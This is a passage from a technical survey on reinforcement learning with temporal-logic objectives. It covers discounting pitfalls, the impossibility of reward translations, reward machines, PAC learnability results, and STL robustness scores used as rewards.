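The added final state reduces every omega-regular objective to a single task, "eventually reach the target". Even this task is difficult for an algorithm that discounts. *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2019) explains why leaving out the discount is risky for Q-learning. Without discounting, an update in a loop of unrewarded states copies the value of the best next state, so if all estimates start at 1, they stay at 1 even if the target is out of reach. The problem arises in end components, and recent work such as *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (2026) considers environments without maximal end components (MECs).

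The four-state MDP from the first section shows what discounting does. Policy 1 is the gamble that reaches the target at once with probability 0.5, and policy 2 is the sure route that leaves the waiting state with probability ε per step. If every step at the target pays 1, the expected returns that Jothimurugan and colleagues derive are

V₁ = γ / (2(1 − γ))

V₂ = εγ² / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ + γε))

Policy 2 has the higher return only if ε > (1 − γ)/γ. At γ = 0.99, this threshold is about 0.0101. If ε is 0.001, V₁ is about 49.5 and V₂ about 8.9, so an agent that maximises the return chooses policy 1, which fails half the time, over policy 2, which never fails.

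Raising γ to 0.9995 corrects the order, with returns of about 1,000 and 1,332. But in an environment where ε is 0.0001, policy 1 would again have the higher return. For every discount factor below 1, there is an ε small enough to reverse the order, and the designer does not know ε.

### The impossibility theorem

A different reward function does not help either. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) proves that no translation to discounted rewards preserves optimality for "eventually reach the target" if the translation may use the states, the actions, the labelling function and the formula, but not the transition probabilities. Whatever reward machine and discount factor the designer chooses, there are transition probabilities under which a reward-optimal policy does not maximise the probability of reaching the target.

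The proof uses an MDP like the one above and assumes that a suitable reward exists, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

1. Suppose first that policy 1 always reaches the target and policy 2 waits for ever. Policy 1 must then have the higher return, by some margin m.
2. Because of discounting, there is a number of steps t after which all remaining rewards together are worth at most m/2.
3. Now give the waiting state an exit to the target, with a probability so small that the agent is almost certainly still waiting after t steps. Policy 2 now succeeds with probability 1, but its return is at most slightly more than m/2 above what it was.
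4. Let policy 1 fail with a tiny probability. Its return barely changes and remains the higher one, although policy 2 is now the better policy.

In the tasks that Abel and colleagues studied, such as always moving in the same direction, a Markov reward failed because it had no memory. Adding memory does not help here. The proof does not rely on the reward machine having finitely many states, so it also covers rewards that depend on the entire history. Alur and colleagues note that a similar proof works for safety. The theorem does not apply to tasks with a fixed horizon, since the designer knows in advance how long the agent can wait.

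One response, mentioned by Jothimurugan and colleagues, is to replace LTL with discounted LTL, a logic in which early events count for more than late ones. Its formulas translate directly into discounted rewards, but they no longer express indifference to delay. The other responses keep LTL and change how the rewards add up.

### Discount factors that depend on the environment

Bozkurt and colleagues use two discount factors. In accepting states of the product MDP, the agent receives a reward of 1 − γ_B and the discount factor is γ_B. In all other states the reward is 0 and the discount factor is γ, which is much closer to 1. A run that stays in accepting states for ever has a return of

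(1 − γ_B)(1 + γ_B + γ_B² + …) = 1

so one can read values as estimates of a probability. Bozkurt and colleagues proved that the value of any policy that depends only on the current product state approaches its probability of satisfying the formula as γ approaches 1, provided that γ_B also approaches 1, but more slowly.

Their experiments used γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999. In the four-state MDP with ε = 0.001, these settings give policy 1 a value of about 0.5 and policy 2 about 0.99, correctly ranking policy 2 higher. In the example with actions A and B, the loop that accepts at every second step has a value of 0.999, and the gamble has a value of 0.6. If each round of the loop took 1,000 steps, however, the loop's value would be only about 0.50, lower than the gamble's.

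So a high enough γ exists for every environment, but how high it must be depends on the transition probabilities. The method of Hahn and colleagues has the same weakness, since ζ must be high enough. Alur and colleagues observe that, in practice, users of that method pick a large default value and hope it is large enough.

The chosen values worked in both of Bozkurt and colleagues' case studies, where a robot moved through a grid of 20 cells and slipped sideways on 20% of its moves. One task was to settle in a safe cell. The shortest route carried a 20% risk of entering an unsafe cell, but the robot learned a detour that succeeded almost surely.

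In the other task, the robot had to keep checking on a baby and returning to its charger, stay out of a danger zone, and notify an adult if it had woken the baby. The automaton for this formula had 47 states, so the product had 940. After 100,000 episodes of training, the robot went back to the charger when the baby was asleep and took the shortest path to the adult when the baby was awake.

*Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) shows that, for fixed discount factors, this reward has a PAC guarantee, which LTL itself lacks. A learner can therefore be confident of nearly maximising the reward without knowing whether the discount factors were high enough for the formula.

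### Eventual discounting

Voloshin and colleagues go further by not discounting between visits to accepting states. Each visit gives a reward of 1, and only these visits discount later rewards. The return is therefore 1 + γ + γ² + …, with one term per visit, no matter how much time passes between visits. Every run that satisfies the formula has a return of 1/(1 − γ). In the four-state MDP with γ = 0.99, policy 1 has a value of 50 and policy 2 has a value of 100 for every ε above 0. Alur and colleagues describe a 2020 scheme from Hahn's group that uses a similar pair of discount factors, one below 1 and one equal to 1.

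Runs that fail can still collect rewards before they do. Let O be the largest expected number of accepting visits that any policy makes in its failing runs. Voloshin and colleagues proved that the policy with the highest return falls short of the best possible success probability by at most

2 · ln(1/γ) · O

If O is 5, the shortfall is at most 0.10 at γ = 0.99 and 0.01 at γ = 0.999.

Jothimurugan and colleagues say that eventual discounting preserves optimal behaviour, but the bound guarantees this only in the limit, as γ approaches 1. Suppose one policy satisfies the formula half the time and otherwise never visits an accepting state, while another always visits accepting states exactly 100 times. At γ = 0.99, the first has value 50 and the second has value (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰)/0.01, or about 63, so the second is preferred even though it never satisfies the formula. Eventual discounting removes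 the dependence on waiting times, which can be extremely long, but the right γ still depends on the environment through O. Because eventual discounting does not discount between visits, Q-learning can also get stuck in unrewarded loops, as described above.

### Limit-average rewards

The limit-average reward is unaffected by any finite delay, so it seems a better match for LTL. For "eventually reach the target", a reward machine can give a reward of 0 until the agent reaches the target and 1 at every step afterwards. The limit average then equals the probability of success, which is 0.5 for policy 1 and 1 for policy 2. Alur and colleagues use this machine for reachability and a similar one for safety.

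Alur and colleagues also proved that this approach fails for □◇b, "b again and again", if the reward machine reads only the labels. During a long stretch without b, a machine with finitely many states must start repeating itself, so it gives the same rewards as it would if b never returned. A run in which b recurs forever but very rarely therefore receives little more reward than a run in which b stops. A gamble with a probability slightly below 1 of producing b at every step receives more, even though it is less likely to satisfy the formula. They left open whether a machine that also reads states and actions could do better.

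Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation to Average Rewards*, proved that it can. They begin with an example in which memory is essential. A car must visit a petrol station exactly once. At each step it can stay in town or drive to the station, from which it can return to town. If p is true on the trip to the station, the formula is

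(¬p) U (p ∧ ○□¬p)

Suppose a Markov reward made the correct behaviour optimal. After its one visit, the car stays in town for ever and receives some reward r at each step. Its limit average is r, because a single visit has no effect on a long-run average. But a car that never visits the station also receives r at each step, so it is equally optimal, even though it satisfies the formula with probability 0. No Markov reward avoids this problem, even if the designer knows all the transition probabilities.

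A reward machine with three states succeeds by recording whether the car has made no visits, one visit or more than one. It gives a reward of 1 per step in the one-visit state and 0 in the others. The limit average is therefore 1 for a car that visits exactly once, even if it puts off the visit for a million steps, and 0 for a car that never visits or visits more than once.

### The general translation

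For an arbitrary omega-regular objective, Le and colleagues start from the product of the environment and a Rabin automaton. They cannot simply give a reward of 1 for every step in an accepting end component, because such a component can contain loops that do not satisfy the formula. Suppose the agent must visit s₁ infinitely often and can either stay in s₀ or go to s₁ and back. Both states belong to one accepting end component, so an agent that stays in s₀ forever would get full reward.

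The machine therefore prescribes one action for each state of the component, so that an agent following these actions meets the acceptance condition with probability 1. In the example, it prescribes going to s₁. The agent receives a reward of 1 per step while it follows the prescribed actions. If it deviates, the machine moves to a state where the reward is always 0. Because the machine gives a reward at every step and not only on accepting transitions, it does not matter how rarely these transitions occur. Choosing the actions requires knowledge of the environment's states, so a machine that reads only labels cannot do it.

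This version assumes the designer knows which transitions are possible but not how probable they are. Without that knowledge, the machine also stores every transition seen so far and computes the components from them. An agent that has deviated gets another chance when it discovers a new transition. Le and colleagues proved that this translation preserves optimality for all transition probabilities. It is also robust, meaning that a policy within 0.01 of the best limit average is within 0.01 of the best probability of satisfying the formula.

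The drawback is that the machine may need exponentially many states when the transitions are unknown, whereas it needs just one more than the automaton when they are known. In the petrol station example, two environment states and three automaton states give a product with six states. With two actions, there are 6 × 2 × 6 = 72 conceivable transitions in the product. The record could therefore take up to 2⁷², or about 5 × 10²¹, different values, although only a few would occur in such a simple environment.

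### Learning in the limit

A correct reward is useful only if an algorithm can optimise it. Most convergence proofs for limit-average rewards assume, roughly, that the agent can always return to any state it has been in. The petrol station machine violates this assumption because a car that has visited twice can never return to having visited once.

Le and colleagues avoid the assumption by solving a series of discounted problems. In round k, the algorithm uses a discount factor of 1 − 1/k and calls a standard learner that returns a policy within 1/k of the best discounted return, except with probability 1/k². These failure probabilities have a finite sum, about 1.64, so with probability 1 the learner fails only finitely many times. From some round onwards, every policy the learner returns is optimal for the limit average and therefore, with their reward machine, for the formula. Their paper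 was the first to prove that an algorithm can learn optimal policies for every LTL and omega-regular objective in the limit without prior knowledge of the environment. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) continues the work on average rewards.

This result is compatible with the impossibility theorem because the algorithm does not use a single fixed discount factor. In the four-state MDP with ε = 0.001, the discount factor is too low through round 1,001, so a learner that solves each round accurately returns the wrong policy until about then and the right one from round 1,002. With ε = 0.000001, the change would come after about a million rounds. Since ε is unknown, the designer can never tell from the number of completed rounds whether the current policy is right.

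## What can be learned from limited experience

Designers have to stop training at some point, so a method that is only certain to find the right policy with unlimited experience is of little help to them. A bound on how much experience is enough would be more useful. Such bounds exist for discounted rewards, but for most LTL formulas they are impossible for any algorithm.

### The PAC guarantee

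PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". The designer chooses a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ, for example 0.1 each. An algorithm has a PAC guarantee if, after N samples (observed transitions), it outputs with probability at least 1 − δ a policy whose value is within ε of the best possible. The designer must be able to calculate N in advance, so N may depend on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities, which are unknown.

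Discounted reward has this guarantee. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, the return is at most 100. Rewards after the first 688 steps add less than 0.1 in total, so the learner only needs to be accurate about those 688 steps. A transition with a probability of one in a million has less than a 0.07% chance of occurring in that time, so a learner that never sees it loses almost nothing.

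Alur and colleagues call an objective robust if the best policy for a sufficiently accurate model of the environment is also nearly the best in the environment itself. Safety is not robust in this sense, as an example adapted from theirs shows. A robot has to stay in safe places forever. It starts in a safe room whose door leads into a pit. A model of this environment might get two probabilities slightly wrong, so that the floor of the room gives way with probability 0.0001 per step and the door leads to a safe place with probability 0.0001. In the model, staying in the room eventually fails, so the best policy is to take the door, which succeeds once in 10,000 attempts. In the real environment, this policy always fails, while staying always succeeds. The same problem occurs with even smaller errors in the model.

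Limit-average rewards are not robust either, since a reward of 1 for each safe step expresses the same task. The translation to average rewards in the previous section therefore gives the learner the right goal but no PAC guarantee.

### Two environments that look the same

*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves the impossibility for "eventually reach the goal" with two tiny environments. Each has a start, a goal, a trap and two actions. In the first environment, a₁ leads from the start to the goal with probability p, and a₂ leads from the start to the trap with probability p. Otherwise the agent stays where it is. In the second environment, the two actions are swapped. An agent that always takes a₁ is certain to reach the goal in the first environment and to end in the trap in the second, however small p is.

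A single exit from the start tells the learner which environment it is in. But the probability that it sees no exit in N samples is at least (1 − p)ᴺ, and in that case its data look the same in both environments. It still has to output a policy. Choosing actions at random does not help, because the success probabilities of any policy in the two environments add up to 1. With a tolerance below ½, no policy is good enough in both. A learner that has seen no exit therefore fails at least half the time in one of them. To keep the failure probability below δ, it needs

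N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

For δ = 0.1, the bound is 161 samples if p is 0.01, 1,609 if p is 0.001, and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. It holds even for a learner that can place itself in any state and try any action there.

The definition in the 2021 paper requires N to be a polynomial in the number of states, the number of actions, 1/ε and 1/δ. The argument also rules out slower algorithms that use exponentially many samples. Both environments have three states and two actions, whatever p is, so once the designer has chosen ε and δ, any formula for N gives a single number. If that number is a million and p is one in a hundred million, the learner will see no exit 99% of the time. In their 2023 work, Yang and colleagues allowed N to be any function of the four quantities, not just a polynomial.

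In 2021 they also ran several existing algorithms for LTL on the pair of environments, with p between 0.1 and 0.001 and up to 100,000 samples. For each value of p, the algorithms eventually found a near-optimal policy almost every time. However, the number of samples needed to succeed 90% of the time rose steeply as p fell, so a user who does not know p cannot tell how long to train.

### Formulas decided within a fixed number of steps

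A formula is finitary if there is a number H such that the first H labels of any run determine whether the run satisfies it. Yang and colleagues proved that an LTL formula has a PAC guarantee if and only if it is finitary.

For example, a ∧ ○a ("a holds now and at the next step") is finitary, with H = 2. The formula ◇a ("eventually a") is not, because a run may still satisfy it even if a never holds in the first million steps. The formula □a ("always a") is not finitary either, because a run may violate it at any later step. The finitary formulas are the smallest of the seven classes in a standard classification of LTL formulas.

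The proof for all other formulas reuses the pair of environments. Every non-finitary formula has a pattern that the agent can repeat any number of times without determining whether the formula is satisfied. For □a, the pattern is a single step in which a holds. Repeating it forever satisfies the formula, but after any number of repetitions, one step without a violates it. Yang and colleagues label the states so that the agent produces this pattern while it waits at the start and satisfies the formula exactly when it reaches the goal. Learning to satisfy the formula is then as hard as learning to reach the goal.

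Combining the environment with an automaton that tracks a finitary formula, as with reward machines, produces an ordinary reward problem with a fixed horizon. Algorithms with PAC guarantees already exist for such problems.

### Objectives beyond LTL

In 2023, Yang and colleagues extended the positive half of this result to objectives that give each run a score instead of a yes or no. The objective must be uniformly continuous, meaning that for any desired accuracy there is a horizon H such that any two runs with the same first H steps have scores within that accuracy of each other. Discounted return meets this condition because discounting makes late rewards very small. An LTL formula gives a score of 0 or 1, so two scores that differ by less than 1 are equal, and the formula meets the condition exactly when it is finitary.

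A designer can show that an objective is continuous by writing a program that reads a run step by step and computes its score to any requested accuracy after finitely many steps. An objective with such a program is called computable, and every computable objective is uniformly continuous. No such program exists for "eventually reach the goal", because on a run that never reaches the goal, the score could always still jump from 0 to 1, so the program would have to keep reading forever.

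Yang and colleagues used this test to prove PAC guarantees for discounted reward machines and for the reward with two discount factors. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, although the only exception they give is artificial.

The theorem guarantees that a finite number of samples is enough, but this number can be much larger than anyone could collect. The proof cuts runs off at H steps and treats every possible history as a separate state. With 100 states, four actions and a horizon of only ten steps, there are about 10²⁶ histories.

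### Knowing something about the environment

The impossibility result applies to exact LTL, in every possible environment, with a number of samples fixed in advance. Relaxing any one of these conditions can restore some kind of guarantee.

One option is to assume a lower bound on the transition probabilities. If the designer knows that every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.01, and the agent tries an action 459 times without leaving a region, the chance that it has missed an exit is below 1%, since 0.99⁴⁵⁹ is about 0.0099. Yang and colleagues cite a 2014 algorithm that uses such a bound to give a PAC guarantee for LTL. Someone who programmed the simulator can easily supply the bound, but in a real warehouse, a sensor that fails once in a million steps would make the bound false, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

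*A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) replaces the smallest probability with a measure of how quickly the environment's long-run behaviour appears. Under a fixed policy that depends only on the current state, a run eventually enters a set of states that it never leaves, and it keeps visiting every state in that set. The recurrence time T is the number of steps after which, with probability at least 1 − ε, the run has visited every state of such a set twice. When several policies are possible, T is the largest value over all of them.

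Their algorithm needs T as an input and builds a model of the product MDP:

1. It counts where each action in each state has led, and treats a pair of state and action as known after k tries.
2. In the model, known pairs have the observed frequencies, while unknown pairs lead to certain success.
3. It computes the best policy for this model, follows it for T steps and updates the counts.
4. It stops when the policy can encounter only known pairs within T steps.

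Because the model is optimistic about unknown pairs, its best policy seeks them out whenever they might matter. With |S| product states and |A| actions, the required number of tries is

k = ln(2|S||A|/δ) · |S|²T² / (2ε²)

and the resulting policy is within 6ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ. The total number of samples is polynomial in T and the usual quantities.

Perez and colleagues tested the algorithm on a small grid where the agent had to keep visiting two cells and avoid a trap. The product had 12 states and four actions, T was 19, ε was 0.05 and δ was 0.1. With these values, the formula requires about 71 million tries for each state-action pair, and training took around 40 minutes. Even with that many tries, the policy's success probability is only guaranteed to be within 0.3 of the best, but they never saw a run return a suboptimal policy. In a second test, on a chain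 of eight states, far fewer tries than the formula requires were usually enough.

A designer who does not know T can calculate an upper bound on it from the smallest transition probability, but the bound is very loose. For 12 states, a smallest probability of 0.2 and ε = 0.05, the bound is about 22 billion steps.

### Making late events count less

Another option is to change what the formula means. Geometric LTL (GLTL), which Michael Littman and others introduced in 2017, gives each temporal operator a small probability θ of expiring at every step. "Eventually reach the goal" then means reaching it before the operator expires, and "always safe" means staying safe until it does. With θ = 0.01, an agent that reaches the goal after 100 steps satisfies the first formula with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37.

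Yang and colleagues proved that every GLTL formula has a PAC guarantee. If all operators expire at the same step, later events cannot affect whether the formula is satisfied, and the probability that such a step has not yet occurred shrinks as the run continues. For one operator with θ = 0.01, the proof gives a horizon of 459 steps at an accuracy of 0.01. For two operators it gives about 46,000 steps, and for the four in the office patrol formula about 460 million. These are upper bounds, so shorter horizons may be enough.

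This approach has the same drawback as discounting. In the four-state MDP from the first section, suppose the sure route has an exit probability of 0.001 per step and θ is 0.01. The gamble scores about 0.50 and the sure route 0.09, so the agent gambles. Perez and colleagues caution that GLTL and discounted LTL differ significantly in meaning from ordinary LTL.

### Convergence without a known end

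A designer who wants to keep exact LTL and assume nothing about the environment can give up the fixed number of samples. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda et al., 2026) takes an algorithm that needs to know the smallest transition probability and replaces that value with a guess. In stage k, the algorithm uses 1/2ᵏ as the guess, the tolerance and the failure probability. It simulates runs, estimates a model and outputs the best policy for that model.

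Early guesses may be too high, but eventually 1/2ᵏ falls below the true smallest probability, and from then on each stage has a valid PAC guarantee. Later, the tolerance falls below the gap between the best policy and the next best. This gap is positive because there are only finitely many deterministic policies that depend on the current state alone. Once the tolerance is smaller than the gap, any policy within the tolerance must be optimal. As with the average-reward method in the previous section, the failure probabilities have a finite sum, so only finitely many stages fail. After some stage, the algorithm therefore outputs only optimal policies.

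This method improves on the average-reward method because the relevant stage depends on properties of the environment instead of a sequence of discount factors. In the four-state MDP with an exit probability of 0.001, the gap between the policies is 0.5 and the guess becomes valid in stage 10, since 1/2¹⁰ is just below 0.001. With an exit probability of one in a million, it becomes valid in stage 20. However, later stages need many more simulated runs, so 20 stages can require far more than twice as many runs as ten. Here too, the learner cannot determine when it has reached the right stage.

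Palasamudram and colleagues tested a version with some practical adjustments on nine standard benchmarks, ten times each. The policies reached their final quality at a median of stage 2. On a benchmark about philosophers who share forks, the algorithm's upper and lower bounds on the success probability only began to converge around stage 16, so for many stages the learner had an optimal policy but could not confirm it. The early success was partly due to easy problems. On at least one benchmark, the best possible success probability was 0, so every policy was optimal.

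The method covers only "eventually reach the target", but other omega-regular objectives reduce to this task, as the previous section explained. The targets are then the product states from which the agent can satisfy the formula with probability 1. The set of these states depends only on which transitions are possible, not on their exact probabilities.

### Acting on a belief about the environment

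A designer can aim for good average performance over environments that seem plausible, instead of a guarantee for every environment. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Hau and Abate, 2026) proposes a method for this. The agent keeps a probability distribution over the possible transition probabilities and updates it after every move. In a small environment, it does this by counting. If staying and leaving start with one imaginary observation each, then after 998 tries without an exit the agent estimates the exit probability at 1 in 1,000, and the estimate never reaches zero. In continuous environments, the agent represents its belief by weighting several neural networks, each of which predicts what happens next.

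The agent plans using the environment's state, the state of the formula's automaton and its belief about which environment it is in. Before each move, it runs a form of tree search, repeatedly drawing a possible environment from its belief and simulating what might follow. It abandons a simulation once the automaton can no longer accept. The agent receives a reward for reaching accepting states and smaller shaping rewards for progress through the automaton.

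Hau and Abate compared the method with a model-free one on a slippery 10 × 10 grid and on Cartpole, a simulation in which a moving cart balances a pole:

| Task | Result, Bayes-adaptive | Result, model-free | Training episodes, Bayes-adaptive | Training episodes, model-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid: reach one goal | 99.3% | 98.1% | 200 | 200 |
| Grid: reach two goals in order, avoid an area | 99.4% | 96.8% | 75 | 125 |
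| Grid: reach three goals in order | 99.8% | 99.5% | 75 | 125 |
| Grid: keep visiting two goals | 4.54 rounds | 3.94 rounds | 300 | 400 |
| Cartpole: keep the pole up, avoid unsafe zones | 200 steps | 200 steps | 180 | 250 |
| Cartpole: the same, and reach a position | 100% | 100% | 160 | 220 |

The final policies were about equally good, but the new method needed 25% to 40% fewer episodes on five of the six tasks. Much of this reduction depended on the shaping rewards. Without them, the new method needed 175 episodes on the task with three goals, more than the model-free method. Tracking the automaton state during planning also helped. After 75 episodes, a planner that didn't track it succeeded only 8% of the time on that task, because it had no record of which goals the agent had already reached.

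The learned model can also make training safer. In a cautious variant, the agent checks whether its chosen action is too likely to violate the formula at the next step, and if so takes the second-best action. Over 40 episodes, this reduced the average number of violations from 21.5 to 18.7, or about 13%. This is weak evidence because the difference is roughly as large as the variation between runs. Hau and Abate do not give a PAC bound, and the quality of the agent's decisions depends on how well its initial belief fits the environment.

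### When episodes have a time limit

Most training uses episodes of limited length, and a time limit makes any formula finitary. In the pair of environments above, suppose the agent has 200 steps to reach the goal, with ε and δ still at 0.1. If p is one in a million, the right action succeeds with probability 0.0002, so either action is within ε of optimal. The choice matters only if p is above about 0.0005, and then 3,056 samples are enough to keep the probability that learning fails below 0.1. The same number of samples works for every p, because a transition too rare to find reliably in that many samples changes the chance of success within 200 steps by at most ε.

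This helps only if the time limit is part of the real task. It may well be for the warehouse errand, since a delivery that takes a year is useless. But a safety rule usually has to hold for much longer than a training episode. A robot that hits an obstacle with probability 0.00001 per step does so in only 0.2% of 200-step episodes, but its probability of hitting one over 100,000 steps is 63%. A PAC guarantee for the episode gives no useful information about that longer period.

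The theorems apply less directly to deep reinforcement learning. The guarantees depend on the number of states, and an environment with real-valued coordinates or camera images has too many for the bounds to be meaningful. The impossibility result does not mean that learning will fail either, since it relies on environments built to hide the one transition that matters. Alur and colleagues note that existing algorithms for LTL work well in practice, even with continuous states, and suggest that realistic environments may have structure that makes learning possible.

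With a time limit, a designer can also test a finished policy without knowing anything about the environment. A standard inequality used by Perez and colleagues gives the number of test runs needed to estimate the policy's probability of success. For an error of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence, 738 independent runs are enough, regardless of how many states the environment has or how rare some of its transitions are. The test measures how often this policy succeeds within the time limit, but it cannot show whether a better policy exists.

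## Scoring how well a formula is satisfied: signal temporal logic

An LTL formula is either true or false of a run. With signal temporal logic (STL), which Maler and Nickovic introduced in 2004, a program can also compute a robustness score, which measures by how much a run satisfies or violates a formula. This score can serve as a reward that gives partial credit.

### Margins, minimums and maximums

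The basic statements of LTL are yes-or-no labels. In STL they are inequalities about measured quantities, such as "the distance to the goal is at most 1 metre". STL's temporal operators also carry time intervals: ◇[0,60] φ means that φ holds at some point in the next 60 time units, and □[0,3] φ means that it holds throughout the next 3. The instruction "get within 1 metre of X in the next 60 seconds and stay there for 3 seconds" becomes

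◇[0,60] □[0,3] (distance to X ≤ 1)

Each inequality has a margin, the amount by which it holds, which is negative if it fails. Fixed rules turn these margins into a score for the whole formula:

| Formula | Robustness score |
|---|---|
| inequality | its margin |
| ¬φ | minus the score of φ |
| φ ∧ ψ | the smaller of the two scores |
| φ ∨ ψ | the larger of the two scores |
| □[a,b] φ | the smallest score of φ in the interval |
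| ◇[a,b] φ | the largest score of φ in the interval |

A run with a positive score satisfies the formula, and a run with a negative score violates it.

Suppose a robot must at some point come within 1 metre of a goal and must always stay more than 0.5 metres from an obstacle. A run of three steps might look like this:

| Step | Distance to goal | Goal margin | Distance to obstacle | Obstacle margin |
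|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −2 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 2 | −1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

"Eventually" takes the largest goal margin, 0.4, and "always" takes the smallest obstacle margin, 0.2. "And" takes the smaller of these, so the run scores 0.2. Even if every distance had been off by almost 0.2 metres, the run would still have satisfied the formula.

### One reward for the whole run

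The score is final only when the run ends, because a later step can still raise a maximum or lower a minimum. But Q-learning needs a reward after each step and maximises the sum of these rewards. The best action may also depend on what happened earlier in the run and, as in other tasks with a fixed horizon, on the time left.

In *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards*, Li, Vasile and Belta (2016) avoided the problem by giving the score as a single reward at the end of each run. Their learning algorithm tries the current policy several times and shifts it towards the runs that scored best, so it never needs a reward for an individual step. They wrote the tasks in a variant of STL with optional time intervals, because a designer who has to set a deadline for every subtask may choose one the robot cannot meet.

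Li and colleagues compared the robustness score with two hand-written rewards on a simulated arm with three joints. One gave fixed points for reaching goals and hitting obstacles, and the other depended on distances, with weights they tuned by a systematic search. When the arm had to reach one goal, the tuned distance reward did about as well as the robustness score. When it had to visit three goals in order, the robustness score did clearly better, and the arm learned nothing useful from the fixed points. But they judged all the policies by their robustness scores, which favours the policy trained on that score.

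A test on a real robot used a more neutral measure, success in test attempts. The robot had to put a slice of bread into a toaster without touching the toaster or the table, keeping its gripper closed until it reached the slot and then opening it. After 80 training rounds of ten attempts each, the policy trained on the robustness score succeeded in all ten test attempts. A policy trained on a hand-tuned reward never learned when to open the gripper.

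### The weakest part determines the score

In the three-step run, the obstacle margin of 0.2 limits the score. If the robot had driven right up to the goal, the goal margin would have risen from 0.4 to 1, but the run would still have scored 0.2. Early in training, the goal margin limits the score instead. If the robot's closest approach to the goal is 3 metres, the run scores −2, and driving into the obstacle doesn't lower it.

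Li and colleagues consider this an advantage because the agent works on whichever part of the task is currently the bottleneck. But the units affect which part that is. Their robot's gripper position ran from 0 to 100, so a gripper error of 40 would outweigh any error in the arm's position measured in metres. They rescaled the margins by hand to prevent this. The designer therefore still has to choose scales, though no longer weights for a sum.

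A smooth approximation gives the other parts some influence. The minimum of two scores x₁ and x₂ becomes

−(1/β) · ln(e^(−βx₁) + e^(−βx₂))

With β = 10, scores of 0.4 and 0.2 give 0.187. Raising the 0.4 to 0.6 gives 0.198, so getting closer to the goal now raises the result slightly. A larger β brings the result closer to the true minimum, and the error for n scores is at most ln(n)/β. The corresponding approximation of the maximum, (1/β) · ln(e^(βx₁) + e^(βx₂)), can exceed the true value. Two scores of −0.05 give about +0.02, so a run that violates the formula can receive a positive score.

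### A higher average score with more violations

When the environment is random, a learning agent maximises the average score over many runs, which is not the same as maximising the probability of satisfying the formula. Suppose a robot must stay more than 0.5 metres from all obstacles and can choose between two routes. In a narrow aisle it always keeps a distance of 0.6 metres, for a score of 0.1. In the main hall it usually keeps a distance of 2.5 metres, for a score of 2, but in 40% of runs a forklift comes within 0.4 metres, for a score of −0.1. The average for the hall is

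0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × (−0.1) = 1.16

An agent that maximises the expected score therefore chooses the hall and violates the formula in 40% of its runs, although the aisle is always safe. Capping the score at 0.1 would give the aisle the higher average, 0.1 against 0.02 for the hall, but the designer would need to know about the two routes to choose this cap. Because of this problem, *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) uses the expected score only to evaluate policies, not as the objective.

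Expected robustness can still be easier to learn from than the probability of satisfaction. Aksaray, Jones and colleagues (2016) compared the two objectives in *Q-Learning for Robust Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, using a grid of 16 cells where an agent had to keep visiting two regions, each at least once every two steps. After 2,000 training episodes, the agent trained on robustness satisfied the formula in 93.6% of test runs, and the agent trained on satisfaction alone in 73.2%. The second agent had therefore not found the policy that maximises the probability of satisfaction, since the first agent's policy did better. Aksaray and colleagues suggest that the first agent learned more because its score distinguished a near miss from a complete failure, while the second had to search almost at random until it succeeded.

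### Adding recent steps to the state

To use Q-learning, Aksaray and colleagues had to turn the score into a sum of rewards. They restricted the formulas to "always φ" and "eventually φ" within a time limit, where φ concerns only a short stretch of the run. The agent's state contains the most recent steps, enough to compute the score of φ at every moment. In the grid task, the state held three positions, so the 16 cells became 676 possible histories. As with other rewards on histories, the number of possible histories grows quickly as the stretch gets longer.

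For "eventually" formulas, the smooth maximum contains the logarithm of a sum over steps, so Aksaray and colleagues dropped the logarithm and gave the agent a reward of e^(β·score) at each step. They claim that the resulting policy's expected score is within about ln(n)/β of the best possible, where n is the number of steps. Their proof assumes that the policy with the highest average sum also has the highest average logarithm of the sum. This holds if nothing is random, but can fail otherwise.

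With β = 50, the value in their experiments, and at most one step per run scoring above 0, a policy that scores 0.9 in every run has an expected sum of about e⁴⁵. A policy that scores 1.0 once in a hundred runs, and otherwise 0, has an expected sum of about e⁵⁰/100, or e^45.4. The method therefore ranks the second policy higher, although its average score is only 0.01. For "always" formulas, such as the one in the task with the two regions, the reward is −e^(−β·score), so rare low scores dominate the sum and the agent learns to be cautious instead.

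### Funnels, tubes and fixed times

If the state includes a clock, the reward can reflect deadlines without any record of the past. Saxena, Sandeep and Jagtap (2022), in *Funnel-based Reward Shaping for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks in Reinforcement Learning*, set a minimum score for each moment and raise it as the deadline approaches. The reward at step t is

ρ(sₜ) + w(t) − ρₘₐₓ, with w(t) = (w₀ − w₁)e^(−kt) + w₁

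where ρ(sₜ) is the score of the current state, ρₘₐₓ is the highest score any state can have, and w(t) is the width of the funnel, which shrinks from w₀ towards w₁ at a rate set by k.

Suppose a robot starts 10 metres from a goal and must stay within 1 metre of it from step 20 to step 40. The current score is 1 minus the distance and the highest score is 1, so the reward simplifies to w(t) minus the distance, and the funnel width w(t) is the farthest the robot may be from the goal at step t. With w₀ = 10, w₁ = 0.1 and k chosen so that the width is 1 at step 20, the permitted distance is about 3.1 metres at step 10 and 0.18 metres at step 40. The robot gets useful feedback from the first step, and if its reward is positive at every step, it satisfies the formula.

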